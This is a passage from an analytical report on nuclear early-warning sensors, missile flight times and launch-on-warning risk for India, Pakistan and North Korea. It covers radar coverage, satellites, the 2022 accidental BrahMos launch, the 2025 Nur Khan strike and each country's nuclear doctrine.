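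How much a second sensor reduces the danger therefore depends on what the government would do without it. In the same invented example, one sensor raises a false alarm about once every three years, and a shared fault makes both sensors report an attack about once every 27 years. If a government would launch on one sensor's report, requiring two makes mistaken launches about nine times rarer. But if it would ride out any warning from one sensor and launch on warning only when two agreed, adding the second raises the rate of mistaken launches from zero to about one every 27 years. The 2004 claim by Mian and colleagues that early warning has "no significant utility" in South Asia is right for a government that would otherwise ride out a warning, but too strong for one that might already act on a single report.

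### Estimates for North Korea and Iran

The same formula gives rough flight times for North Korea and Iran. CSIS's *Hyunmoo-2A* records that in September 2017 South Korea fired two missiles six minutes after a North Korean launch. South Korea chose a range of 250 km to match the distance to the launch site. One missile hit its simulated target and the other failed.

The Sentinel's *Iran-Israel conflict* puts Israel and Iran roughly 1,300 to 1,500 km apart, while NDTV gives the shortest distance between them as about 900 km. Israel can also launch missiles from aircraft much closer to Iran. CP24's *Sparrows and ‘U.S.-made retribution’* (2026) cites press reports that Israeli F-15s fired Blue Sparrow ballistic missiles, with a range of about 1,000 km, in the operation that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Aviationist (2026) reports that boosters from these missiles were found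 in Iraq.

The figures below are estimates. They include free-flight time plus two minutes for powered flight and re-entry, and are based on the assumption that a well-placed radar has a track after 110 seconds, as at Ambala.

| Route | Distance | Flight time | Time left after radar tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan to New Delhi (from Sargodha) | 581 km | 8 min | 6 min |
| India to Lahore (from Agra) | 608 km | 8 min | 6 min |
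| Either of these routes, flattened trajectory | about 600 km | 5 min | just over 3 min |
| South Korea to North Korea | 250 km | 6 min | 4 min |
| Israel to Iran, launched from the ground | 1,500 km | 11 min | 9 min |
| Israel to Iran, launched from an aircraft | up to 1,000 km | up to 9½ min | up to 7½ min |

The Korean flight time is probably too long, since a small solid-fuelled missile may burn for less than a minute. The longest route, from Iran to Israel, is a better test of the formula. The Week's *How long will it take for Iranian ballistic missiles and drones* (2025) gives a missile flight time of 12 minutes. The formula gives about 11, and it should be slightly low at that distance.

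Israel's experience suggests that 110 seconds is optimistic. According to The Times of Israel's *IDF Home Front Command set to alter warning times for Iranian attacks*, the military planned to give civilians about ten minutes' warning once it detected a launch, and to sound sirens 90 seconds before impact. Fabian's *IDF: Operational factors rather than technical issues* reported that during the war of March 2026, phone alerts typically came four to eight minutes before the sirens, but only one to three minutes before them on one evening. If the sirens followed the plan, a typical alert went out between two and a half and six and a half minutes after launch. The military may have detected the missiles well before it alerted the public, but delays of this length would use up at least half of a five-minute flight.

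### What has changed since 2003

More powerful radars would not detect the missile from Sargodha any sooner, because the horizon sets the time of first detection. Moving a radar from 437 km to 200 km from the launch site would reduce the lowest altitude at which it could see the missile from 38 km to about 14 km. This might save half a minute, but would leave the radar more exposed to attack. The use India could make of a radar track has changed more than the time of detection. Interceptors can use a track that arrives too late for a prime minister to act on, and The Hitavada's *India tests new missile systems* (2026) reports that India carried out three flight tests in two days in June 2026 of interceptors meant to destroy ballistic missiles inside and outside the atmosphere.

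Neither India nor Pakistan had an infrared warning satellite in 2003. Two Indian companies now hope to supply satellites that can detect launches. Digantara plans to launch two in 2026–27 (The Week, *Indigenous startup Digantara ventures into tracking missiles from space*, 2025), and SatLeo Labs plans a constellation of 15 with heat sensors (Kadidal, *Indian firm develops satellite-based thermal sensing for missile detection*).

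CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)* says the newer American satellites can see very close to the ground and return to each spot faster than the type Mian and colleagues considered. Satellites like these would give India more looks at a missile before its engine stopped, but would add at most about half a minute to their lead over the radar. Detecting launches at lower altitudes may also cause more false alarms, because a sensor that sees through damp air loses some of the protection against sunlit clouds that Arms Control Wonk (2008) describes.

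Newer missiles have mostly made warning harder. Pakistan has developed the Ababeel, a ballistic missile that can carry several warheads. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* argues that tracking several warheads on different paths during a flight of five to ten minutes effectively shortens the time for a decision. This is a greater problem for interceptors than for confirming an attack, since both a satellite and a nearby radar can detect the single rocket before the warheads separate. South Korea has announced the deployment of the Hyunmoo-5, a conventional ballistic missile designed to penetrate buried targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *North and South Korea Invest in New Missiles*. North Korean leaders sheltering underground may therefore have to worry about a conventional missile that arrives within about six minutes.

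The 2003 calculation does not cover cruise missiles. India first used them against Pakistan in May 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May*. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said afterwards that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a BrahMos missile heading for the Nur Khan air base might be nuclear (NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* quotes his remarks). He had a political interest in stressing the danger, but the figure is plausible. A BrahMos covers nearly a kilometre a second, so if it flew at an altitude of 100 metres, a ground radar at the base would first detect it less than 40 seconds before it arrived.

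## The sensors India and Pakistan have

India has radars that can track ballistic missiles, while the radars Pakistan has disclosed are mainly for detecting aircraft. Neither country appears to have an infrared warning satellite. Each would therefore have to judge a ballistic missile attack from radar alone, and neither has dual coverage as US Strategic Command defines it.

The evidence for both countries is thin. Borja and Ramana, who pieced together a description of India's nuclear command system from public reports, found reliable information extremely hard to get. In *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) warn that Indian media often exaggerate or play down Pakistan's weapons and that Pakistani media embellish them. Purchases and flight tests are fairly certain because they leave several traces. A radar's published range is often just the manufacturer's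 claim, repeated by reporters.

| Type of sensor | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Radar for tracking ballistic missiles | Green Pine and Swordfish; talks on a Russian Voronezh | None disclosed; China has offered a missile-defence system |
| Ground radar for aircraft | Military and civilian radars in one network | Chinese, American and home-built radars |
| Airborne radar | Israeli-equipped and home-built aircraft; more planned | Swedish and Chinese aircraft; a newer Chinese type expected |
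| Infrared warning satellite | In development | No public plan |
| Imaging satellites | Optical, radar and infrared | Six launched in the 16 months to June 2026 |

### India's missile-tracking radars

India bought two Green Pine radars from Israel in the early 2000s. Israel had developed Green Pine to guide its Arrow interceptors, and India wanted it for the same purpose. With Israeli help, India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) then built a version called Swordfish. Indian officials have said that Swordfish has a range of 600 to 800 km and that an improved model has a range of 1,500 km.

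The extra range is of little use against Pakistan's shorter-range missiles. If the beam can point no lower than three degrees, as Mian and colleagues assumed for Green Pine, a missile 600 km away must be about 60 km up before the radar can detect it. At 1,500 km it must be about 260 km up, but the missile in their simulation peaked at 250 km on its longest flight. An improved Swordfish would help more against Chinese missiles, which come from farther away and climb higher.

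The best public evidence that these radars work is India's series of interceptor tests, most recently in June 2026, because an interceptor needs an accurate track to hit its target. But in a test the crews know roughly when and where the target will appear. India has not disclosed how many Swordfish radars it has, where they all are, or whether crews run them around the clock. A radar that operates only during tests and crises would give no warning of a surprise attack.

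In 2021 the Indian navy commissioned INS Dhruv, a ship with large radars for tracking missiles in flight. It can be positioned to cover directions that the land radars don't, but one ship can't keep a constant watch, and it also has to measure India's own missile tests.

The sea is a growing gap in India's early-warning coverage. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* describes a nuclear-capable Pakistani cruise missile that has a range of 450 km, hugs the terrain and can be launched from a submarine. Pakistan commissioned the first of its new Hangor-class submarines, which are to carry the missile, on April 30, 2026. India could not know in advance which part of the Arabian Sea to watch. Even if it could, the Green Pine radar would be poorly suited to detecting the missile because it flies low.

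### The talks on a Russian radar

In December 2024, Mishra's *India May Acquire Advanced Russian Radar System* reported that India and Russia were close to a deal worth more than $4 billion for a Voronezh early-warning radar. A team from the Russian manufacturer, Almaz-Antey, had visited India the month before. According to EurAsian Times' *Capable Of Tracking Stealth Fighters & Ballistic Missiles, Russia To Arm India*, the radar would stand at Chitradurga in the southern state of Karnataka, and Indian companies would make at least 60 percent of it. Neither government appears to have announced a contract since.

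The radar would have large blind spots at that site. Shephard Media's *US sanctions fail to rattle India* gives the radar a range of 6,000 km, reaching beyond Beijing. But a missile over Beijing would have to be about 2,400 km up to clear the horizon at Chitradurga, about twice as high as an intercontinental missile normally climbs.

The more surprising gap is in the north, where India's most powerful radar, at Chitradurga, would miss the whole flight of a missile on an efficient path from Sargodha to New Delhi. Sargodha is about 2,000 km from the radar and New Delhi about 1,600 km. Halfway between the two cities, the missile would have to be about 260 km up for the radar to detect it, but it would peak at about 150 km. The radar would do much better against a missile fired from near Karachi toward the southern tip of India, because that missile would climb to about 460 km and pass fairly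 close to the site.

The Voronezh-M, the likely model, can detect only what is above its horizon because its signals pass straight through the upper atmosphere. EurAsian Times mistakenly describes it as a radar that bounces its signals off the upper atmosphere to reach beyond the horizon. Some radars do work that way, but they use lower frequencies.

The article also points out that several Voronezh radars can check one another's detections. But they would all be radars, so India would still lack dual phenomenology.

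### India's airborne radars and combined air picture

Radar aircraft matter most against low-flying threats. India has three large ones with Israeli Phalcon radars and a few smaller ones with an Indian-built radar called Netra. For a radar at a height of 9 km, a missile flying at 100 metres comes over the horizon about 370 km away, ten times as far as for a radar on the ground. The actual detection range may be much shorter, because a cruise missile's weak echo is hard to pick out from the strong echo of the ground behind it.

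The Indian air force has too few airborne warning aircraft to watch every approach, and it is trying to get more. A collection of press reports circulated by DRDO (2026) includes a plan for 12 airborne warning systems on Brazilian and French aircraft. In July 2026 Adani Defence agreed to develop a larger type with DRDO on six modified Airbus A321s, according to *Adani Defence & DRDO to Build India's Next-Gen Airborne Surveillance Platform* (2026). The A321s are due to enter service in 2032–33.

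India's Integrated Air Command and Control System combines data from these aircraft with data from ground radars, satellites, drones and civilian airports, and with reports from mobile observation posts. An observer who sees an aircraft provides a second type of evidence, so the network has a limited form of dual phenomenology against low, slow targets in daylight. Observers cannot help confirm a ballistic missile in space.

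Borja and Ramana could not establish whether this air picture reaches the people who would authorise a nuclear strike. Some reports say that it goes to higher command posts, and a retired air force official has argued for sending it to the nuclear forces in real time. If India does this, one software fault could show a false track to the air force and the nuclear command at the same time. Staff at the nuclear command post would need a direct line to at least one radar to detect the error, as American officers had in 1979.

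### Pakistan's radars

Ali (2025), writing for a Pakistani think tank, lists Chinese YLC-2 and YLC-18 radars, American TPS-77 radars and Chinese ZDK-03 radar aircraft in Pakistan's network. Pakistan also flies Swedish Erieye radars on Saab 2000 aircraft. Ali says the network tracked more than 70 Indian aircraft on May 7, 2025. That number comes from one side of the conflict, but Pakistan was clearly able to follow a large air operation.

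Air-defence radars are poorly suited to following ballistic missiles because they usually search only up to about 30 km, since aircraft fly no higher. An Indian missile heading for Lahore from 600 km away would spend most of its flight above that height and drop back into view only about 20 seconds before it landed. Operators can point some of these radars higher, which slows the search, but there is no public evidence that Pakistan uses them to watch for ballistic missiles.

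Pakistan has also started building its own radars. Defence Security Asia, a news site that tends to repeat manufacturers' figures uncritically, gives one of them, the AM-350S, a range of 350 km. Even if that figure is right, the radar would be too far from most Indian launch sites to detect a missile while its engine was burning.

China may supply better sensors. Janes reports that in June 2025, a month after the fighting with India, the Pakistani government said China had offered it KJ-500 radar aircraft and the HQ-19 missile-defence system. The HQ-19 is meant to intercept ballistic missiles, so it needs a radar that can track them, and that radar could become Pakistan's first real early-warning radar. But in April 2026, The News' *Pakistan likely to acquire AEW&C aircraft from China* (2026) still described the KJ-500 as expected.

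All these radars feed one display. Khan (2019), a former Pakistani brigadier, gives one of the more detailed public accounts in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*. He writes that each of the three services keeps its own surveillance picture, and that the National Command Center merges them with data from satellites and drones. He also quotes the military's 2012 announcement, after a test of its own missile, that the command system could monitor a missile's flight path in real time. Following a missile that reports its own position is much easier than finding an enemy's, so the announcement is not evidence of an early-warning capability.

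### Imaging satellites and warning satellites

Pakistan launched six Earth-observation satellites in 16 months, nearly as many as in all the years before, according to The Week's *Built to watch India?* (2026). The orbit of one, PRSC-EO3, concentrates its passes over Pakistan and northern India. Another, HS-1, splits light into many narrow bands, which can help analysts tell a painted decoy from a real vehicle. India has far more Earth-observation satellites, including the Cartosat series, which takes sharp pictures in visible light, and the Risat series, which uses radar to see through cloud.

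None of these satellites can reliably detect a missile launch. A satellite about 500 km up moves over the ground at about 7 km a second. If its pictures cover a patch 15 km long, a launch site stays in the frame for about two seconds. The engine of the missile that Mian and colleagues simulated burned for 95 seconds. A satellite that photographs the site once a day has about a one in 900 chance of passing during those 95 seconds, and six satellites have about a one in 150 chance. Even if one does, the picture has to reach a ground station and somebody has to look at it, and the missile may have landed by then. A warning satellite in high orbit covers the whole region every few seconds and sends its data to the ground immediately.

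Although it measures heat, India's Microsat-TD is an imaging satellite, not a warning satellite. It photographs the ground at night from low orbit and cannot see through cloud. An unnamed Indian space official quoted by Borja and Ramana said that it would take at least four Risat satellites to look at a particular spot every day. Daily coverage is reasonable for finding a new missile base but far too infrequent for timing a launch.

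Satellite images can change how likely an attack seems before any radar reports one. If they show missile launchers leaving their garrisons, a single radar report becomes far more alarming. But the images are not a second detection of a missile, and a commander who treated them as one would make the mistake that Bruce Blair feared at NORAD. SIPRI's *The role of space systems in nuclear deterrence* (2023) likewise lists surveillance and missile early warning as separate uses of space.

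India has wanted a real warning satellite since at least 1999, when its draft nuclear doctrine called for early warning from space. According to The Tribune's *Space will decide future wars*, DRDO's chairman, Samir Kamat, has said it is working on systems to detect missile launches early. DRDO does not seem to have published a launch date for a satellite.

Digantara's two warning satellites, planned for 2026–27, are India's nearest prospect of detecting missile launches from space. The Bengaluru company began by tracking space debris and launched a satellite for that purpose in January 2025, according to *Digantara to offer space-based early warning system for missile detection* (2025). It raised $50 million in December 2025, and its chief executive, Anirudh Sharma, told Nishanth P in *India's Digantara advances space-based surveillance, missile-tracking capabilities* that $25–30 million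 of this would go to equipment in space. In April 2026 Sharma told The Week that the company was still trying to solve the problem of launch detection. He said India's interceptions in May 2025 relied on radar and took place as the missiles re-entered the atmosphere. There is no public sign that Digantara or DRDO has yet put a working warning satellite in orbit.

Two satellites would not be enough if they fly in low orbit. A satellite at 500 km has less than 4 percent of the Earth's surface in view, so two could observe a given launch site about 7 percent of the time on average. A missile launched at any other time would produce no infrared report, so the lack of a report could not rule out a launch. India would need dozens of satellites in low orbit, or a few in high orbit with much better telescopes. Still, the $4 billion reportedly under discussion for the Voronezh is 80 times what Digantara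 raised, and only the satellites would give India a second phenomenology.

Pakistan has announced nothing similar. The Institute of Strategic Studies Islamabad's *Space-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) lists three countries with early-warning satellites: the United States, Russia and China.

### Warning data from partners

Neither country has early-warning satellites, but each could in theory use data from another country's. American satellites can detect a launch from Pakistan, and Chinese ones can presumably detect a launch from India.

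In 2005 a US State Department spokesman said that the United States was ready to help India with early warning, command systems and missile defence. Borja and Ramana found no confirmation that India received any such technology. An agreement signed in 2020 gives India access to American maps and satellite imagery, which are different from alerts about a missile in flight.

There is somewhat more evidence that China helps Pakistan, although again not with launch warnings. In July 2025 the Indian army's deputy chief, Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, said that China had given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments during the fighting in May. Pakistan's army chief denied receiving outside support. The Week also infers close intelligence sharing from China's role in launching Pakistan's satellites, which is plausible but indirect. Information about where Indian units are would help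 Pakistan choose targets, but not detect a missile launch.

Either partner might pass on a warning informally during a crisis. Without an established link, however, officials would have to relay it by telephone, and a ballistic missile from Sargodha reaches New Delhi in about eight minutes.

### The missile that India fired by accident

On the evening of March 9, 2022, an Indian air force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. Pakistan's military spokesman, Major General Babar Iftikhar, said the next day that the Pakistani air force's operations centre had picked up a fast object inside India at 6:43 p.m. The object suddenly turned towards Pakistan, crossed the border and came down near Mian Channu at 6:50, after flying 124 km into Pakistan at about 40,000 feet (12 km), where airliners fly. It carried no live warhead and hurt nobody.

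India said nothing publicly until March 11, when its defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the incident deeply regrettable. Pakistan complained that it had not been informed immediately and asked for a joint investigation, which India did not agree to. In August 2022 the Indian government dismissed three officers after an inquiry found they had departed from standard procedures. The air force later argued in court that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors plugged in.

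A missile at 12 km is above the horizon of a ground radar up to about 390 km away, so Pakistan's radar operators could track it from when it was over India until shortly before it fell. They knew its speed, height and course, but not what it carried or whether anyone had meant to fire it.

An infrared warning satellite could not have answered either question. An accidental BrahMos launch looks the same to infrared and radar sensors as a deliberate one, so a second report would have had a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two.

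The satellite might even have misled Pakistan, because a command that insisted on reports from both types of sensor might have dismissed a real missile. A BrahMos has a rocket booster that burns for only a few seconds, low in the atmosphere, where the air hides its plume from a traditional early-warning satellite. It then flies on a ramjet, a simple jet engine without a compressor, whose exhaust is much fainter than a ballistic missile's. American satellites detected some large supersonic bombers, so they might detect a BrahMos at high altitude, but nobody could count on it.

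The satellite could have shown that nothing else was coming. Suppose India would include ballistic missiles in 90 percent of deliberate nuclear attacks, and the satellite would detect them 90 percent of the time. It would then detect nothing in 19 percent of such attacks and in practically every accident, so a lack of detections would cut the odds that a nuclear attack was under way about fivefold. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is the same as for the Norwegian rocket in 1995.

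Pakistan probably reached a similar conclusion without a satellite. One missile, in peacetime, with no Indian mobilisation, made little sense as an attack. Journalists reported at the time, citing unnamed sources, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something seemed wrong. If so, Pakistan came close to retaliating with a conventional missile for an accident. It would have learned more from a telephone call from India during those seven minutes than from any sensor. The two armies had a hotline, but India did not use it in time.

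### The strike on Nur Khan

In the early hours of May 10, 2025, the last day of a four-day conflict, Indian BrahMos missiles hit Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, next to the capital. India also struck several other bases, including Sargodha. Kristensen and colleagues note that Pakistan later published repair contracts for a number of the bases, which supports India's claims of damage. Nur Khan was especially sensitive because the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, has its headquarters nearby.

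The prime minister's adviser, Rana Sanaullah, spoke of 30 to 45 seconds to judge the warhead in a television interview that July. Lokmat Times' *'Pak military had less than a minute to react'* (2025) quotes him as also saying in the interview that people on the Pakistani side could have misunderstood the missile and launched the first nuclear weapon. The story comes from an Indian news agency, which presented his remarks as an admission of defeat, but he was warning about the danger of nuclear war.

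The time he gave fits a missile flying at about 100 metres. In 2022 the same type of missile was visible for about seven minutes, almost entirely because it flew at 12 km. A radar aircraft in the right place might have detected the low-flying missile several minutes earlier, if it could distinguish the missile's echo from the ground's.

Pakistan's best evidence that the warhead was conventional came from outside its warning network. India treats the BrahMos as a conventional weapon, and Indian missiles had been landing in Pakistan for three days without a nuclear explosion. Neither more time nor an infrared satellite would have shown what was in the warhead, and the satellite would probably have detected nothing. But radar or satellite data showing no ballistic missiles in the air would have added to the evidence, much as in 2022.

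Sanaullah's account also assumes that Pakistan needed to decide before the missile landed. After 45 seconds, everybody would have known whether there had been a nuclear explosion. If there had not, a nuclear response would have been a catastrophic error. A government needs to decide before impact only if it intends to fire first or fears that the explosion will kill the people who would give the order. That fear is reasonable when the target is next to the nuclear headquarters, but the remedy is a second command post elsewhere rather than identifying the warhead faster.

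It is unclear how close Pakistan came to considering nuclear use. The prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons, that day. The defence minister first played the meeting down and then said it had never happened. Kristensen and colleagues cite a study that found less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises between the two countries.

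### What each government says it would do

India has declared a policy of no first use. Under its 2003 doctrine, it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or forces, although it keeps the option of nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack.

A strict reading of this condition rules out launch on warning. No sensor can tell whether a missile in flight is nuclear, so India cannot know that the condition has been met until a warhead explodes. Official statements mostly fit this reading. In 2013 Shyam Saran, a former chairman of the National Security Advisory Board, described a command system meant to survive a first strike, and drills for surprise attacks "under the no first use limitation". India would have less need of either if it planned to fire before an attack landed.

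The main evidence on the other side is how India now stores some of its missiles. Recent Agni ballistic missiles travel in sealed canisters from which crews can fire them quickly. The strategist Bharat Karnad, whom Borja and Ramana quote, argues that this lets India launch on warning and even strike first. IMPRI's *India’s Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads* discusses a 2026 SIPRI finding that India, which once kept its warheads apart from their missiles, has begun to deploy warheads in peacetime.

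These changes make a quick launch possible, but they don't show that India plans one. A canister also protects a missile from the weather and makes it easier to move and hide, which helps it survive an attack. Submarines can also survive an attack, which reduces the pressure to fire early. To launch on warning, India would still need sensors that its leaders trusted and an order that reached the crews within two or three minutes, and on present evidence it has neither. The doubts about India's policy are more about whether it would strike first. Khan notes that some Indian policymakers and strategists have hinted at pre-emptive attacks on Pakistan's nuclear forces, which would require good imaging satellites but no early warning.

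Pakistan has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Khalid Kidwai, who used to run the Strategic Plans Division and now advises the National Command Authority, said in May 2024 that "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy". Pakistan's doctrine of full spectrum deterrence includes short-range weapons for use against an invading army. In 2002 Kidwai named four situations that might lead to nuclear use: the loss of much territory, the destruction of a large part of the armed forces, economic strangulation, and serious internal unrest stirred up from outside. The list does not include a warning of incoming missiles, and leaders would learn of all four situations from events on the ground over hours or days.

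Khan thinks neither country is likely to launch on warning, because the distances are too short and the command systems cannot yet guarantee timely and accurate information. He also rejects launch under attack, by which he means firing once enemy missiles have begun to land, because it is too dangerous and depends on warning that neither country is likely to get. He expects "launch on orders", in which the central command survives the first attack, or avoids it by moving, and then sends an order through communications with several backups.

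How Pakistan stores its weapons supports him, at least in peacetime. A former head of its missile programme said in 2013 that it kept each warhead in three or four parts at different places. Nobody could assemble and fire such a weapon during an incoming missile's eight-minute flight. In a crisis, though, Pakistan would assemble its warheads, attach them to missiles and disperse them. It might also authorise some commanders in advance to fire if they lost contact with the leadership. A false alarm would then be much more dangerous, even if Pakistan had never planned to launch on warning.

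Khan is less reassuring in a footnote, where he writes that the region is moving towards ready weapons and launch on warning. The two statements are compatible if he thinks poor sensors are holding back this change, in which case better sensors could speed it up. Sharma, Digantara's chief executive, expects the opposite. He told The Week that countries have less reason to attempt a surprise attack when they know the other side will detect it. He has a commercial interest in selling satellites, and his argument is incomplete. Detection deters a surprise attack only if the victim can use the warning, for example to intercept the missiles or move its leaders to safety. If it only has time to fire its own missiles, deterrence depends on launch on warning.

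## North Korea's sensors and its retaliation law

North Korea has weaker sensors than India and much broader legal grounds for using nuclear weapons. It has no known infrared warning satellite, and its known radars are mainly for air defence, so it appears to have no dual coverage against ballistic missiles. A law of September 2022 allows it to fire nuclear weapons if its leaders come under conventional attack or if it judges that such an attack is coming, so a false warning of a conventional strike could start a nuclear war.

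Outsiders know little about North Korea's sensors. In *North Korea's Strategic Situational Awareness Capabilities*, Arterburn (2020) cautions that any account from public sources is probably incomplete, and cites earlier researchers who found the same unverified statements repeated across reports. Satellite photographs are better evidence, but they can show only that a radar exists, not how well it works.

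### Ground radars

Most of the known ground radars guide anti-aircraft missiles. Vasily Kashin, a Russian analyst quoted by Warrior Maven, lists four old Soviet missile systems and a newer North Korean one, the KN-06, which resembles early versions of Russia's S-300. The KN-06's radar steers its beam electronically. Nobody outside North Korea knows how many of these systems exist.

Like Pakistan's, these air-defence radars probably search no higher than about 30 km. A South Korean ballistic missile on an efficient 250 km flight would peak at about 60 km and spend more than two and a half minutes above the radars' search height. Unless the crews already knew where to point them, the radars might detect the missile only briefly on the way up and again during the last half-minute of flight.

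Radars have a limited line of sight at low altitude, especially in mountains, according to *Developments of North Korea’s Land-based Air Defense Systems* (2024), from the research website 38 North. A cruise missile or drone can therefore stay hidden behind a ridge until it is very close.

Fighter pilots could in theory identify an intruder by eye, which would provide a second kind of physical evidence. But the MiG-21, the backbone of North Korea's air force according to the Heritage Foundation (2026), first flew in 1955. Vu, a political scientist at Boston College, says that North Korean pilots fly less than 30 hours a year, while pilots generally need 200 to stay proficient.

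South Korea and Japan also lack infrared warning satellites of their own. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) explains that cost and complexity have kept them reliant mainly on land and sea radars. But both are allies of the United States, which has such satellites.

### The radar aircraft

A satellite photograph from March 3, 2025, published in 38 North's *Quick Take*, shows North Korea's first radar aircraft at Pyongyang's airport. It is a converted Ilyushin Il-76, one of three that the state airline had used for cargo. Workers moved it to a maintenance area in October 2023 and fenced it off. By late February 2025 it had a large radome (a protective radar cover) on top of its fuselage. The radome has a triangular design like that on some Chinese aircraft, which carry three fixed radars that each cover 120 degrees.

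The aircraft's main advantage is a more distant radar horizon. Like India's radar aircraft, it could in principle detect a low-flying missile from about 370 km away. It can also look down into valleys that ridges hide from ground radars. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h would need almost 25 minutes to cover that distance, although the radar might not pick out the missile's weak echo until much later.

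The aircraft would help less against ballistic missiles because distances in Korea are short. If a missile takes off 250 km away, the curve of the Earth hides only the first 5 km of its climb from a ground radar. Hills and the lowest usable angle of the beam hide somewhat more, but the aircraft's radar would still detect the missile only seconds earlier.

The aircraft also measures the same physical effect as the ground radars, so it could expose a fault in one of them but could not provide dual phenomenology.

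In Euronews' *North Korea upgrades air force with new early warning aircraft*, the South Korean defence expert Jung Chang Wook estimates that North Korea would need at least four early-warning aircraft to monitor South Korea around the clock, because the aircraft must rotate between flying, maintenance and crew training. By that estimate, one aircraft could be on watch for about six hours a day. Even if North Korea converted the other two Il-76s, it would have only three. Fuel shortages could reduce those hours further. Vu notes that the United Nations prohibits sales of aviation fuel to the country.

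### The spy satellite

North Korea put its first spy satellite into orbit in late 2023, and Euronews reports that foreign experts question its capability. The satellite photographs the ground and has no known ability to detect launches. Like the Indian and Pakistani imaging satellites, it would pass over any one launch site for only seconds each time.

As in South Asia, the satellite's pictures could still affect a decision. If they showed more American bombers at a base, Kim Jong Un might be more inclined to believe a false radar report, and the satellite could not correct the report in the roughly six minutes a missile would take to arrive.

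### How much Russia has helped

Analysts disagree about who helped North Korea build the radar aircraft. In Radio Free Asia's *North Korea to have first early warning aircraft, satellite image shows*, the Taiwanese analyst Jyh-Shyang Sheu thinks Russia is the more likely helper, since its own A-50 radar aircraft is also based on the Il-76. The triangle on the radome suggests Chinese help, though 38 North says this is not conclusive. Both theories are guesses based on the aircraft's appearance. Thomas Shugart, an American analyst, told Radio Free Asia that the project was still "very much baby steps", because there was only one aircraft and it would have to work closely with other systems.

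Reports of Russian help with weapons are more specific, but they have little to do with early warning. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, cites a Japanese news report from June 2026 that Russian technical feedback had made North Korea's ballistic missiles more accurate. The original source was an unnamed intelligence official from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. Vu writes that Kim has been interested in Russian fighter jets since 2024 but has not received them.

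If Russia supplied anti-aircraft missiles, their radars would strengthen North Korea's network without adding a second type of sensor. Warnings from Russia's infrared satellites would add a second type, but there seems to be no public evidence that Russia shares them. Kim would also have to trust a foreign government to pass on an alarm within minutes.

### The 2022 law and later changes

North Korea's earlier nuclear law, from 2013, was narrower. It allowed nuclear use to repel or retaliate against an attack or invasion by a hostile nuclear state, according to the text reproduced in *DPRK's NC3 System* (Cheon, 2019). Only the supreme commander, Kim, could give the final order.

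The law that replaced it on September 8, 2022 lists five situations in which North Korea could use nuclear weapons. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* finds that they cover almost every imaginable crisis, including a threat to the leadership, an imminent attack of any kind, a long conventional war and a catastrophe that endangers the state. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport 2022) highlights the phrase "judged to be on the horizon", which allows North Korea to fire before an attack has begun.

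A separate clause covers an attack that endangers the nuclear command system. In that case, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. Davenport reads this as a warning that killing Kim would not prevent nuclear retaliation.

Most experts expect people, not a machine, to carry out the strike that the law says would happen "automatically". 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) notes that the law also provides for a command organisation, appointed by Kim, to assist him from the decision to its execution. According to the article, Kim would probably prepare an order in advance, with fixed launch sites and targets, which surviving leaders would not be meant to reconsider.

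Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggested a different procedure in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. A senior party official might authorise the strike by confirming that Kim had been killed. This matters for false alarms because the official would have a chance to discover that Kim is alive.

North Korea later added its nuclear policy to its constitution in September 2023, according to DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023). A further revision, probably from March 2026, became public that May. Article 89 of the revised constitution gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and permits him to delegate authority over their use to the state nuclear command organisation.

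Experts disagree about how much the article changes. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) describes it as a step towards decentralised control. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says it very probably puts existing wartime plans into writing. Han Ki Bum, a former deputy director of South Korea's intelligence service, told DW that it enshrines Kim's exclusive right to use nuclear weapons. 38 North's interpretation is the most plausible, since the article allows Kim to delegate but does not oblige him to, and a government that fears for its leader's life would need such plans.

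Fox News reported in May 2026 that an updated North Korean provision required an automatic strike if an attack endangered the command system. The sentence it quoted is nearly identical to the clause in the 2022 law, so the report is weak evidence of a new rule.

### What could trigger an automatic strike

Under India's policy, leaders have to know whether a warhead is nuclear, which no sensor can detect in flight. North Korea's automatic clause avoids this problem because a conventional attack can also trigger it. North Korea's leaders would instead have to know whether the attack endangered the command system, which depends on where the weapons would land.

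South Korea's Kill Chain plan calls for conventional strikes on North Korea's missiles, and possibly its leaders, if a North Korean attack appears imminent. A North Korean radar might show that a missile was heading for the Pyongyang area, but not whether its target was a launcher or Kim's bunker. The target is even harder to predict if the missile can steer in flight.

Conventional and nuclear targets also overlap near the border. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an August 2026 report by a South Korean government think tank found that North Korea was increasingly placing nuclear-capable missiles and rocket launchers with front-line artillery units. South Korean fire aimed at ordinary guns could therefore hit nuclear forces, whose commanders might think a campaign to disarm them had begun.

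What the sensors could detect would depend on the weapon. The last column of this table shows the hypothetical case in which North Korea had an infrared warning satellite.

| Attack on the leadership | What radar could detect | What an infrared warning satellite could add |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | A track, if a radar searched high enough | The launch, at about the same time |
| Low-flying cruise missile | Little from the ground until the last minutes; possibly more from the air | Probably nothing |
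| Bombs from F-35A stealth fighters | Possibly nothing | Probably nothing |
| Jamming or cut cables | Nothing reliable | Nothing if its data could not get through |

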